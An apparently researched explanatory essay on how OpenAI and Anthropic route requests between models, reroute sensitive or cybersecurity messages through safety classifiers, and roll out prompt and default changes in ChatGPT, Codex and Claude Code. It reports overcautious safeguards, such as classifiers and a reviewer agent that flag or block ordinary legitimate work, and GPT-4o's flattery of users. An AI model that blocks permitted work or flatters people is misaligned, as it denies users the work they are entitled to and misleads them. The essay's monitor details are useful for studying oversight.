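
The position of the boundary then determines what users get:

| Boundary | Questions sent to the reasoning model | Good answers | Average wait | Units of computing |
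|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 953 | 17.8 seconds | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 943 | 10.4 seconds | 2,400 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 913 | 4.9 seconds | 1,350 |
| Fast model only | 0 | 893 | 3 seconds | 1,000 |

An engineer who moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts computing by 44% and more than halves the average wait. The change also loses 30 good answers, because the success rate on the 150 questions with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 falls from 90% to 70%. Nothing changes for the people who asked the other 850. Both models' weights are unchanged, so repeating the tests that OpenAI ran on each model would not reveal any difference.

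No setting is obviously correct. Lowering the boundary from 0.75 to 0.5 takes 35 more units for each additional good answer, and lowering it again to 0.25 takes 140. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the question. Someone checking a contract would gladly wait 40 seconds, but someone settling a bet might not.

### Launch day

GPT-5 became the default for logged-in users on Thursday 7 August. On Friday, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't explain what broke or say which model was wrongly receiving questions, but "way dumber" suggests that the fast model was answering questions meant for the reasoning model.

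In the example with a boundary at 0.5, such a failure lowers the number of good answers modestly, from 943 to 893. But among the 200 questions that should have gone to the reasoning model, good answers fall from 175 to 125. People trying a heavily promoted new model tend to ask it hard questions, so the failure probably affected early reviewers more than ordinary users.

An engineer watching error rates and response times might even think the service had improved, because it answers faster and uses less computing. An engineer who counted requests reaching the reasoning model would see the problem within minutes, because the number would drop to almost nothing. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it had an alarm on that count, or whether its staff noticed the fault before users complained.

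Many users didn't know that GPT-5 had a router. Fortune (2025) reports that they had assumed GPT-5 was one model trained from scratch, when it was a network of models, some of them weaker and cheaper. The critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Anyone who formed an opinion of it on Thursday may have been judging only its faster models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, observes that with this release, deployment architecture became part of what the public calls the model. A fault in the router therefore looked like a fault in GPT-5 itself.

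The router can't explain all the complaints. Some of the complaints in the first days concerned the API, where developers chose their model directly and a broken router in ChatGPT would not have affected them. Other people missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from the menu along with other older models when it introduced GPT-5. They found the replacement too reserved and professional.

### The repairs

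In a post on Friday, Altman said GPT-5 would "seem smarter starting today", which implies that the switch was working again. OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary so that people would get the right model more often, although Altman didn't say in which direction. The company would show more clearly which model was answering, make it easier to turn on thinking by hand, and double the usage limits for subscribers to Plus, its standard paid plan. Plus users would be able to keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did.

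OpenAI was under pressure, so it made sense to repair the switch and move the boundary on the same day, but doing both made the result harder to interpret. If answers improved on Saturday, users could not tell whether the cause was the repair or OpenAI sending more questions to the reasoning model than it had originally planned. Altman published no figures that would separate the two causes.

By 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". All paying users had GPT-4o back in the menu and could turn on a setting that restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The notes don't mention older models returning for free users. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

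Bringing back GPT-4o was an unusual rollback because OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and let each paying user decide whether to return to the old model. This was a good remedy for a complaint about taste, since people disagreed about which model was better. But OpenAI had been trying to reduce GPT-4o's flattery since April, and the people most attached to the model may have included some it had harmed.

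### Who got GPT-5 first, and who could go back

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "slowly rolling out" to free, Plus, Pro and Team users worldwide, with Enterprise and Edu customers to follow soon. It gave no percentages or durations for the steps and did not mention a canary release. The rollout was unfinished and behind schedule when Altman wrote on Friday, so some users must have been unaffected by the broken switch because they did not have GPT-5 yet.

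That protection may have been accidental. Altman attributed the delay to the size of the change and mentioned that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. A company that releases a product gradually because it doesn't have enough servers may widen the release as soon as it has more, even if answers have got worse. Altman's post mentions no quality checks between the steps, and the repair went out before the rollout had finished.

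On 7 August, OpenAI released new models and a new router, removed old models, added selectable personalities and changed voice mode. Altman said the company had expected "some bumpiness" from launching so many things together. OpenAI could have kept the old menu for a few weeks and added the router as one more option. People who disliked the automatic choice could then have easily kept choosing models themselves, and OpenAI could have learned from how many did.

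While the router was down, paying users could bypass it by selecting GPT-5 Thinking by hand, but this helped only if they guessed that the router was at fault. Free users could not select the reasoning model from a menu. They could type "think hard", but this probably did little, because the router had to interpret the phrase.

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-5.1, more carefully. Paying users received it before free users, starting on 12 November, and could still select the GPT-5 models for three months. By June 2026, OpenAI's general practice was to keep old models in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor arrived. It removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice.

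Releasing a model to paying users first is still a poor substitute for a canary release. Subscribers probably ask harder questions and use the product more than free users do, so a difference between the two groups could come from the people instead of the model. Giving the model to a random 1% of each group would allow a fair comparison. OpenAI may well run such comparisons, but its release notes for GPT-5.1 don't describe one.

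### The switch disappears for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its release note for GPT-5.2 that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking in a menu. Other paying users kept the automatic switch.

OpenAI's stated reason, "to maximize choice", is not very convincing, because the change took an option away from free users. OpenAI wrote that they could "still" choose reasoning, which means they already had that option, and they lost automatic switching. A setting to turn switching on or off would have given them more choice. OpenAI introduced one for paying users the following March.

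The magazine Wired, which spotted the note, reported two details that help explain the decision. After GPT-5 launched, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. An unnamed source also told the magazine that the router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users.

One reading is that OpenAI wanted to save money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* takes this view and suggests that the company was betting people wouldn't notice. A sevenfold rise in the number of free users receiving expensive answers is a large cost for OpenAI, since those users pay nothing. When free users had to ask for reasoning, fewer than one in a hundred did so on a given day, so OpenAI could expect that making it manual again would remove most of the cost.

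People may instead have preferred quick answers. The reported fall in daily users fits this explanation, as do OpenAI's other decisions. In September 2025 it gave paying users a control for thinking time and lowered the default for Plus, because some people found the waits too long. It shortened the default again in January 2026, writing that it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and made another small cut on 3 February. But shorter thinking also reduces costs, so OpenAI could have made the same decisions mainly to save money.

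Low manual use of reasoning is ambiguous too. Some of the other 99% had presumably tried it and disliked the wait. Others may never have opened the menu, or may not have known that a slower model would do better on their question. Daily use can be a misleading measure, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well on the same kind of measure in April. A free user who quickly gets a wrong answer about a tax rule may return the next day, unaware of the mistake, while one who waits 40 seconds for a correct answer may gradually stop using ChatGPT.

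In December, OpenAI removed the switch first for users who paid nothing or very little, which suggests that cost at least determined the order. If speed had been the only concern, OpenAI would have had reason to remove it for everyone at once. If the report about daily users is accurate, OpenAI was also paying more for a feature that made its product less popular, which would have been another reason to remove it.

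Losing automatic switching may also have affected free users less in December than it would have in August. In November, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Instant "light adaptive reasoning", which let the fast model think briefly about harder questions. If GPT-5.2 Instant kept this ability, it could do part of what the router had done. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 and removed automatic switching on the same day, so a free user who noticed better or worse answers that week could not tell which change was responsible.

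### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

OpenAI removed automatic switching for paying users in stages. In March 2026 it replaced the "Auto" entry in the main menu with a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it introduced a simpler menu with Instant, Medium and High, plus higher levels for Pro subscribers, and let users choose whether Instant could switch to Medium. On 14 September it retired this automatic switching for Plus and Pro users worldwide.

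By mid-2026, OpenAI had only partly kept Altman's promise to show which model was answering. According to a help page from that time, ChatGPT always displayed a trace of the model's thinking when a user selected Thinking by hand, but not always when Instant switched automatically and thought only briefly. In August 2026, OpenAI also made the tone of its quick and slow answers more alike, so that moving to a higher level would not feel like entering a different mode. This makes conversations smoother but removes a clue that users could have used to detect a switch.

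Most paying users now set the effort themselves. When GPT-6 arrived on 7 October, GPT-6 Sol powered every level from Instant to Extra High, and only Pro used a different model, GPT-6 Astra. For these users, OpenAI had largely kept a promise it made 14 months earlier in the GPT-5 system card, to combine fast answers and reasoning in a single model "in the near future". OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November, says that the menu entry "Latest" leads to the newer GPT-6.2 for users whose menu already lists it, and to GPT-6 for other users. Two subscribers who both choose "Latest" at Medium can therefore get different models during a rollout.

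Free and Go users get a smaller model called Luna and can press a Think button to make it reason for longer on harder questions. OpenAI said in its 7 October release note that these users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day, but its help page from late November lists GPT-5.6 Luna. One of the pages may be out of date, or the rollout may have stalled, and a free user has no easy way to find out.

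Several automatic choices remain:

- On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while the user has Instant selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the person's reasoning allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls it.
- A subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro is switched by ChatGPT to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a lower level of effort.
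- Since April 2026, ChatGPT has sometimes answered common factual questions with "Fast answers", which ignore the user's past chats and memory. Users can turn these off.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that, from December 2026, ChatGPT, its agent Work and the programming tool Codex will share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI will count tokens instead of messages, so advanced models and complex tasks will use more of the allowance, while Instant chat is exempt. A subscriber who asks for long reasoning about a holiday itinerary may have less left for programming that evening. Users now partly make the trade-off between quality and cost that the router once made out of sight. OpenAI has not disclosed how large the new allowance will be.

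OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September, except that ChatGPT can still change models by itself for safety purposes.

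## Rerouting for safety in ChatGPT and Codex, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that the tone of replies changed when a conversation became personal. OpenAI was testing safety rerouting, which passed those messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. In February 2026, programmers who had selected OpenAI's newest coding model in Codex found that an older one was answering. OpenAI had publicly mentioned both kinds of rerouting beforehand, but had not made them easy to notice in the products.

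### How one message gets a different model

A safety router uses a classifier to estimate the risk in a message, whereas the router that came with GPT-5 chose a model mainly by difficulty. If the risk score is above a threshold, the router sends the message, normally with the conversation so far, to a model that the company trusts more with such topics. The classifier then scores the next message, and if the score is low, the original model answers it.

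Suppose someone is planning a holiday with GPT-4o and writes that since their mother's death they can't see the point of going. The classifier flags the message and a GPT-5 model answers it, though the menu still shows GPT-4o. When the person then asks about train times, GPT-4o answers again, with the GPT-5 model's reply now in its context.

Rerouting let OpenAI add protection without retraining GPT-4o, which it had restored for paying users in August despite the model's tendency to flatter. The company could keep GPT-4o in the menu and send the most sensitive messages to a different model.

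### Why most rerouted messages can be harmless

How well rerouting works depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are risky. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages and 1,000 of them are risky. Its classifier catches 95% of the risky messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The router then sends 950 risky messages and 19,980 harmless ones to the other model, so more than 95% of the rerouted messages are harmless.

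In general, if a share *π* of messages is risky, and the classifier flags a share *r* of the risky ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are correct is *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*). Engineers call this share precision, and they call *r* recall. With the same classifier, precision changes enormously with the base rate:

| Risky messages per million | Risky messages rerouted | Harmless messages rerouted | Harmless share of rerouted messages |
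|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 95.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 19,800 | 67.6% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 18,000 | 15.9% |

If one message in 1,000 is risky, the classifier must flag fewer than about one in 1,050 harmless messages for most of its flags to be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary reroutes but misses more risky messages. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of the risky messages and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. It reroutes 17,982 fewer harmless messages but misses 150 more risky ones, so it avoids about 120 unnecessary reroutes for each additional miss. The lower threshold is easy to defend if a reroute means a slightly stiffer answer and a miss can mean that a chatbot encourages someone's suicidal thoughts, but it is harder to defend if a reroute ruins an afternoon's programming.

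Even a small error rate is noticeable to frequent users. If 2% of harmless messages trigger a false alarm, someone who sends 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one reroute, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, false alarms will be concentrated among people whose ordinary subjects resemble risky ones, such as novelists, the recently bereaved and computer security staff. Many other users may never be rerouted.

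OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out content about cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which rates how risky it is. On a set of hard user prompts, the reasoning model had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. At those rates, it would flag 778 of every 1,000 risky prompts, along with about 1,300 that were not risky. On the coding model's responses, recall was higher, at 88.8%, but only 24.1% of the flags were correct.

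These figures don't apply directly to live traffic. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor should make fewer mistakes per message in ordinary use. But risky messages are presumably much rarer there than in the test, which would lower its precision.

Using two stages reduces the base-rate problem. If 5% of a million messages concern security, and those 50,000 include all 1,000 risky ones, then 2% of the messages that reach the reasoning model are risky, compared with 0.1% of all messages. However, the harmless messages that remain are the ones that most resemble attacks.

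### Users find the test in ChatGPT

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The next month, it announced that it would route some conversations by their emotional content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

In late September 2025, ChatGPT was testing automatic switches between models, and users of GPT-4o were already complaining about its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. The system chose the model for each message, and the switch was temporary. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

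The Decoder points out that this category was broader than the one OpenAI had announced. A person who complains about a bad day at work, for example, has raised an emotional topic but is not in acute distress. A broader category causes more messages to be rerouted, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

Users had meanwhile identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user known as Lex found that ChatGPT often switched to it for harmless messages that were just emotional or personal. Questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. There seemed to be another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for requests that might involve something illegal.

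Lex's tests show that harmless messages were rerouted, but not how often this happened in ordinary use, because Lex chose the prompts. They also don't show whether the classifier was wrong. If OpenAI wanted every emotional message to go to the stricter model, many of these reroutes were correct by its own standard, and the users were disagreeing with the policy. Turley did not define a sensitive topic or give error rates or the number of users in the test.

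### Hidden overrides and people in distress

Many of the angriest users were subscribers who had paid for a choice of models. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu "basically UI theater". Users had no setting to turn the rerouting off, an experience Nield compares to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

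He also thinks OpenAI clearly has a responsibility to vulnerable users, especially young ones. The mental health crises that journalists later documented among ChatGPT users support this view. A safeguard that users could turn off would have protected such people poorly, because someone who believes that only GPT-4o understands them is likely to turn the safeguard off, probably just when they need it.

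That is a good argument for not letting everyone opt out, but it doesn't justify hiding the switch, because OpenAI can reroute a message and tell the user. Someone who has just confided something painful could take a notice as a rejection, which may be a reason for tact, but a suddenly colder reply with no explanation could also feel like a rejection.

OpenAI later added the note "Used GPT-5" under some replies, with a short explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. A participant in a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, quoted the company's help text. According to that text, the label is the "source of truth" about which model answered, and a model's own statement about its identity can be wrong. Users who followed Turley's September advice to ask ChatGPT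 which model was active may therefore have got a false answer.

The label was also easy to miss. One participant wrote that on a computer it appeared only when the user hovered over a tiny information icon, and that the mobile app didn't show it at all. The same person had screenshots of rerouted messages they considered neither sensitive nor emotional, and concluded that OpenAI was moving people to GPT-5 because it cost less to run.

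Saving money does not convincingly explain the system Turley described, because that system could switch users to a reasoning model, which uses more computing. It more plausibly explains switches from GPT-4o to an ordinary GPT-5 model. Participants in the thread argued about this using OpenAI's list prices, but as one of them said, companies set prices for many reasons other than cost.

Diana complained that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat since about 9 October. She rated earlier writing 14 out of 14 for qualities such as subtext and inner voice, and newer writing 4 out of 14. She did the scoring herself and published only a short Spanish sample of each, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. Rerouting might explain part of the change, since a scene about guilt or trauma could easily trigger the classifier. But she wrote that developers who used the API had noticed the change too,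 and ChatGPT's router would not have affected them. Comparing labelled and unlabelled replies to the same prompt would have been a better test.

### The separate update of 3 October

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI also updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress better and guide people towards help outside the chat. More than 170 mental health experts contributed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the work made responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less common.

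This figure measures the quality of one model's answers against its 15 August version, so it does not show that rerouting worked. The router could still miss a distressed person talking to GPT-4o, who would then get no benefit from a better GPT-5. The two changes could also reinforce each other, because correct rerouting helps more if the model that receives the message has improved. OpenAI could measure the router's own contribution by comparing GPT-4o's answers with its replacement's on the same flagged messages, but the addendum does not include this comparison.

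### Codex: an older model in the logs

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. Among other safeguards, it said it would send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. People who often did high-risk security work would have to verify their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

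In the system card, OpenAI said it chose high recall over precision and warned that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use by accident. It tested the monitor for two months with outside experts, who spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat it. These tests mostly looked for dangerous requests that the monitor let through, so they were less suited to measuring how many ordinary programmers it would interrupt.

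A week later, on 12 February, a Pro subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning found that it had become much slower and felt very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted the result on the forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026). The log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had completed the response.

Speed alone would have been poor evidence of rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day and wondered whether the servers were overloaded. The log showed which model had handled only that one response, but this was still better evidence than ChatGPT users had in September, when they had to infer a switch from the style of the replies.

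A bug reportedly caused some of the false alarms, in addition to those OpenAI had expected from a monitor with low precision. Programmers cannot tell the two kinds apart, because in both cases a harmless request goes to GPT-5.2. OpenAI can fix the bug without reducing safety, but making the monitor less sensitive to prevent the other false alarms would mean missing more real attacks.

According to a response quoted in the forum thread, OpenAI planned to add notifications in every version of Codex to "make users aware that they are being rerouted", with a link to the verification programme. The participant who quoted it wrote that OpenAI was using false triggers to take the model away from people who already had it. The subscriber from Hacker News later reported that the switch was back even though they had completed verification.

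OpenAI had disclosed the rerouting in its system card, but a programmer who gets a worse answer is unlikely to connect it with a sentence in a long safety document. They may rewrite their request, blame their own code or accept the weaker model's work. The forum participant also quoted a different rule for the API, where suspicious activity could lead to an error instead of a reroute. An error is more disruptive, but a developer sees it immediately and can count how often it happens.

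### How the checks look in late 2026

OpenAI describes a more visible arrangement for Codex in a help page on GPT-5.6, written before that model reached ChatGPT. If a request about cybersecurity or biology needs another automated check, Codex notifies the user that it may take longer. The answer continues if the check finds it safe; otherwise, the user gets a message that Codex can't show the content. During the check, the user can retry with a faster, less capable model, but OpenAI promises not to switch models silently "through this control".

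The change makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a harmless request that passes the check still gets an answer from the chosen model, only later. Fewer people have reason to be angry, even with the same base rate and classifier. But the promise covers only one control and doesn't rule out other rerouting, such as the safety switching that remains in ChatGPT.

If an account has recently sent many requests that the system classifies as risky, checks may run for a time on all of its requests to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including those unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI planned to apply this across products, so activity in Codex could slow down a person's chats in ChatGPT. Misclassifying a few requests could therefore affect a whole account, and reporting the mistake with a thumbs-down doesn't remove the checks immediately.

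OpenAI applies stricter rules to its specialised security models in the API. It rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", a level above "High". According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can lead to an error or a temporary loss of access, sometimes for a whole organisation. The page doesn't mention rerouting to another model. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the checks and that they may flag legitimate defensive work.

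OpenAI has also kept working on the notices. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists "clearer safety-block explanations" in a version dated 29 October, more than eight months after users found GPT-5.2 in their logs.

### A reviewer's prompt, withdrawn after four days

Codex also has a safety check that works through a prompt. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it needs permission to exceed those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate reviewer agent can decide on these requests instead of the user. The reviewer is a language model with instructions, so editing a few sentences of those instructions can change what it permits.

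In July 2026, OpenAI changed those instructions and soon changed them back. Version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program left alpha testing on 9 July, according to *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). On 13 July, version 0.144.2 restored the previous review policy after "rolling back a prompting regression", according to OpenAI's release note. The best available account of the withdrawal is a blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), which quotes that note.

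"Regression" means only that something had become worse. Vaughan writes that the reviewer had begun to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. If so, the new prompt was too strict, but the quoted note doesn't confirm Vaughan's account.

If the alpha versions already contained the new prompt, the alpha phase should have given OpenAI a chance to catch the fault while it affected fewer users. But alpha users are volunteers, and their projects may differ from those of other users. The rollback came as a new version of a program that runs on users' own computers, so anyone who did not update presumably kept the faulty prompt.

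### Should safety changes go out slowly?

A staged rollout is easy to justify for a new personality or a cheaper default model, because little harm is done if 99% of users keep the old version for a few more days. With a safety change, those 99% go without protection that the company believes they need, and some of them may come to serious harm. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that safety changes should roll out quickly, since the company preferred many false alarms to missing dangerous requests.

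The argument for making safety changes slowly is that they can be as faulty as any other change. In Codex, false alarms moved people doing legitimate work, including some who defend computer systems, to a less capable model. False alarms can also make a safeguard less effective. OpenAI warns in the system card that they create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for its reviewers, which can delay the discovery of real attackers.

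Under the same invented 52-hour schedule as for the chatbot's prompt edit, with steps at 1%, 5% and 25% of traffic, a staged rollout of a working safeguard would deprive users of the equivalent of about 45 hours of full protection. If full protection prevents ten serious harms per day, about 19 harms would occur that an immediate release would have prevented. If the safeguard is faulty and someone notices after 20 hours, the staged rollout would avoid about 19 of the 20 hours of damage that an immediate release would have caused.

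If one in ten such changes is faulty, this slow schedule is worthwhile only when a faulty version does at least 21 times as much harm per hour as a working one prevents. That could be true of a reviewer prompt that prevents a rare accident but stops thousands of programmers from working, but it is unlikely for a router that gives some people a stiffer reply and protects others from a model that encourages their delusions.

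The numbers also depend heavily on how long it takes to notice a fault, and some classifier faults show up quickly because software can count the flags. Suppose a product gets a million requests an hour and a bug raises the share it flags from 2% to 10%. A canary release with 1% of the traffic would collect about 1,000 flags in its first hour instead of the usual 200. An engineer could stop the release the same morning, so a two-day schedule would be unnecessary.

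A company can also run a new classifier on live traffic without acting on its decisions. Before any user gets a different model, the company can see how many messages the classifier would reroute, and reviewers can check a sample for mistakes where privacy rules allow. An extra day of this would have barely delayed ChatGPT's emotional routing, since OpenAI had announced the plan earlier in September and was still testing at the end of the month.

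In an emergency, when a model in use is doing serious harm and a known earlier version is safer, it is usually right to return to that version at once. Every hour spent at a 1% rollout prolongs the harm, and the company already has good evidence of how the earlier version behaves. A newly written prompt or classifier has no such record, even if the people releasing it are in as much of a hurry.

Counting flags won't reveal that a classifier has begun to miss dangerous messages, because missed messages aren't flagged. The count may even fall, which could be mistaken for a drop in false alarms. To catch this, engineers need to send the canary a fixed set of known risky messages and check that it still flags them.

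## Claude Code, March and April 2026: a default, a cache and one line of a prompt

In Claude Code, the model works on a programming task in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code before it reports back. In March and April 2026, many users complained that the tool had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed, and the API was not at fault. The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

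| Change | Live | Models | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Restored the old default |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Fixed the code |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removed the line |

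The first two changes overlapped for twelve days. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three was live, except that users who had not yet installed the new version still had the bug.

### Medium effort

Besides thinking time, the effort setting governs how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, according to Anthropic's July 2026 guide *Claude Code effort level and model selection*. An agent on lower effort may therefore read fewer of the files that depend on the one it is about to edit.

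When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort level to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Long thinking also used up their allowances faster. Suppose a hard step takes 9,000 tokens of thinking at high effort and 3,000 at medium, and the model produces 75 tokens a second. The user waits two minutes at high and 40 seconds at medium, and an allowance of 900,000 tokens covers 100 such steps at high or 300 at medium.

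Anthropic's internal evaluations had found medium effort slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, with fewer very long waits, and the company decided that the loss of quality was worth accepting. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. But a slight average loss can be a large loss on hard problems, and someone who uses Claude Code mainly for hard problems would have lost much more quality than the average suggests.

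Anthropic announced the change in a dialog that let people opt out. After complaints, it added notices at startup and a selector for the effort level. It also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for one turn, but most users stayed on medium.

Most people kept the default, but that was weak evidence that they preferred it. Some presumably liked the speed, while others may not have connected the setting with their problems. One user in the same Hacker News thread noticed the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost a day of work to it. A dialog about effort appears when people are about to start on something else, and the bad edit comes later, when it looks like any other mistake by a model. To choose the level for each task, users also have to predict which tasks will be hard.

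On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision because users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and turn it down for simple tasks. By the time it wrote its account, the default was high for most models and the even higher xhigh for the new Opus 4.7.

### Five turns of a session

A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation again on every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning, its commands and their results. Anthropic's servers keep the intermediate results of processing this text in a prompt cache for a while, so normally only the newest message needs full processing.

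After an hour without activity, the cached results expire and the servers must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. On Hacker News, Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single message after a break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's limit. Anthropic tried giving advice on social media and showing a tip in the product to start a new conversation. It also experimented with dropping old tool results, old messages or old reasoning, and dropping reasoning worked best.

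The change of 26 March was supposed to discard all but the most recent block of reasoning only once, on the first message after an idle hour, when the servers had to process the whole conversation anyway. Claude Code would then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, it also sent the API the instruction to keep only the most recent block with every later request in that session.

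Suppose a programmer spends two turns fixing prices on a shop's website and then takes a 90-minute lunch break. On turn 3, Claude considers moving the rounding code into a shared tax module but decides against it because the invoicing system uses the same module. It leaves this reasoning out of its reply. On turn 4, it writes a test. On turn 5, the programmer asks it to remove duplicated code.

In the table, each block of reasoning has the number of the turn that produced it. The first request contains 100,000 tokens and each later one adds 20,000. A thousand cached tokens cost 1 unit of the user's allowance, and a thousand newly processed ones cost 12. (The blog VibecodeHQ estimated that one cache miss can cost 12 times as much as a normal interaction.)

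| Turn | Earlier reasoning sent, as designed | Earlier reasoning sent, with the bug | Cost as designed | Cost with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 340 | 340 |
| 3, after lunch | 2 | 2 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 3 | 380 | 1,920 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 400 | 2,160 |

On turn 5 the faulty version has lost the reasoning from turn 3. Claude still has the code it wrote and the commands it ran, but not its reason for leaving the tax module alone. It may now move the rounding code there and break the invoices. Users described this kind of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The loss was worse when users sent a follow-up message while Claude was using a tool, because that message started a new turn and even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared.

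The costs rise because a cache only works for text that is identical from the beginning. Once Claude Code removes a block from the middle of a conversation, the servers have to process everything after that point again. In the example, turns 4 and 5 together cost 4,080 units instead of 780. The higher figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the servers reprocess the entire conversation each time, while text before the removed block might still come from the cache. The change was meant to make long sessions cheaper but made many of them more expensive, and Anthropic believes the cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

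### A corner case for some and a habit for others

The caching change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company still took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, and tests rarely leave a session idle for an hour. A test that did would also have needed at least two turns after the break, because the faulty version worked as intended on the first. Two other experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One involved message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public version could miss it too.

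For some customers, idle sessions were normal. Willison had 11 open on his computer after recently closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Programmers leave sessions idle when they attend meetings, eat lunch or go home at night. Anthropic could have checked how common idle sessions were, without reading any conversations, by counting those that users resumed after an hour.

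Some users doubted the company's stated aim of reducing delays. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". The company's account mentions both the delay and the cost to users, and reprocessing 900,000 tokens takes computing power whoever pays for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* places the changes in the context of an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. Saving capacity could easily have been a further motive, but it would not explain the bug, which used more capacity.

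One participant in the Hacker News thread suggested that Claude Code instead show people how much of their allowance resuming with the full context would use, and how much they would save by dropping old reasoning, then let them choose. This would have added another question to a product that already had many, but few people would mind if their choice could use up much of an afternoon's allowance.

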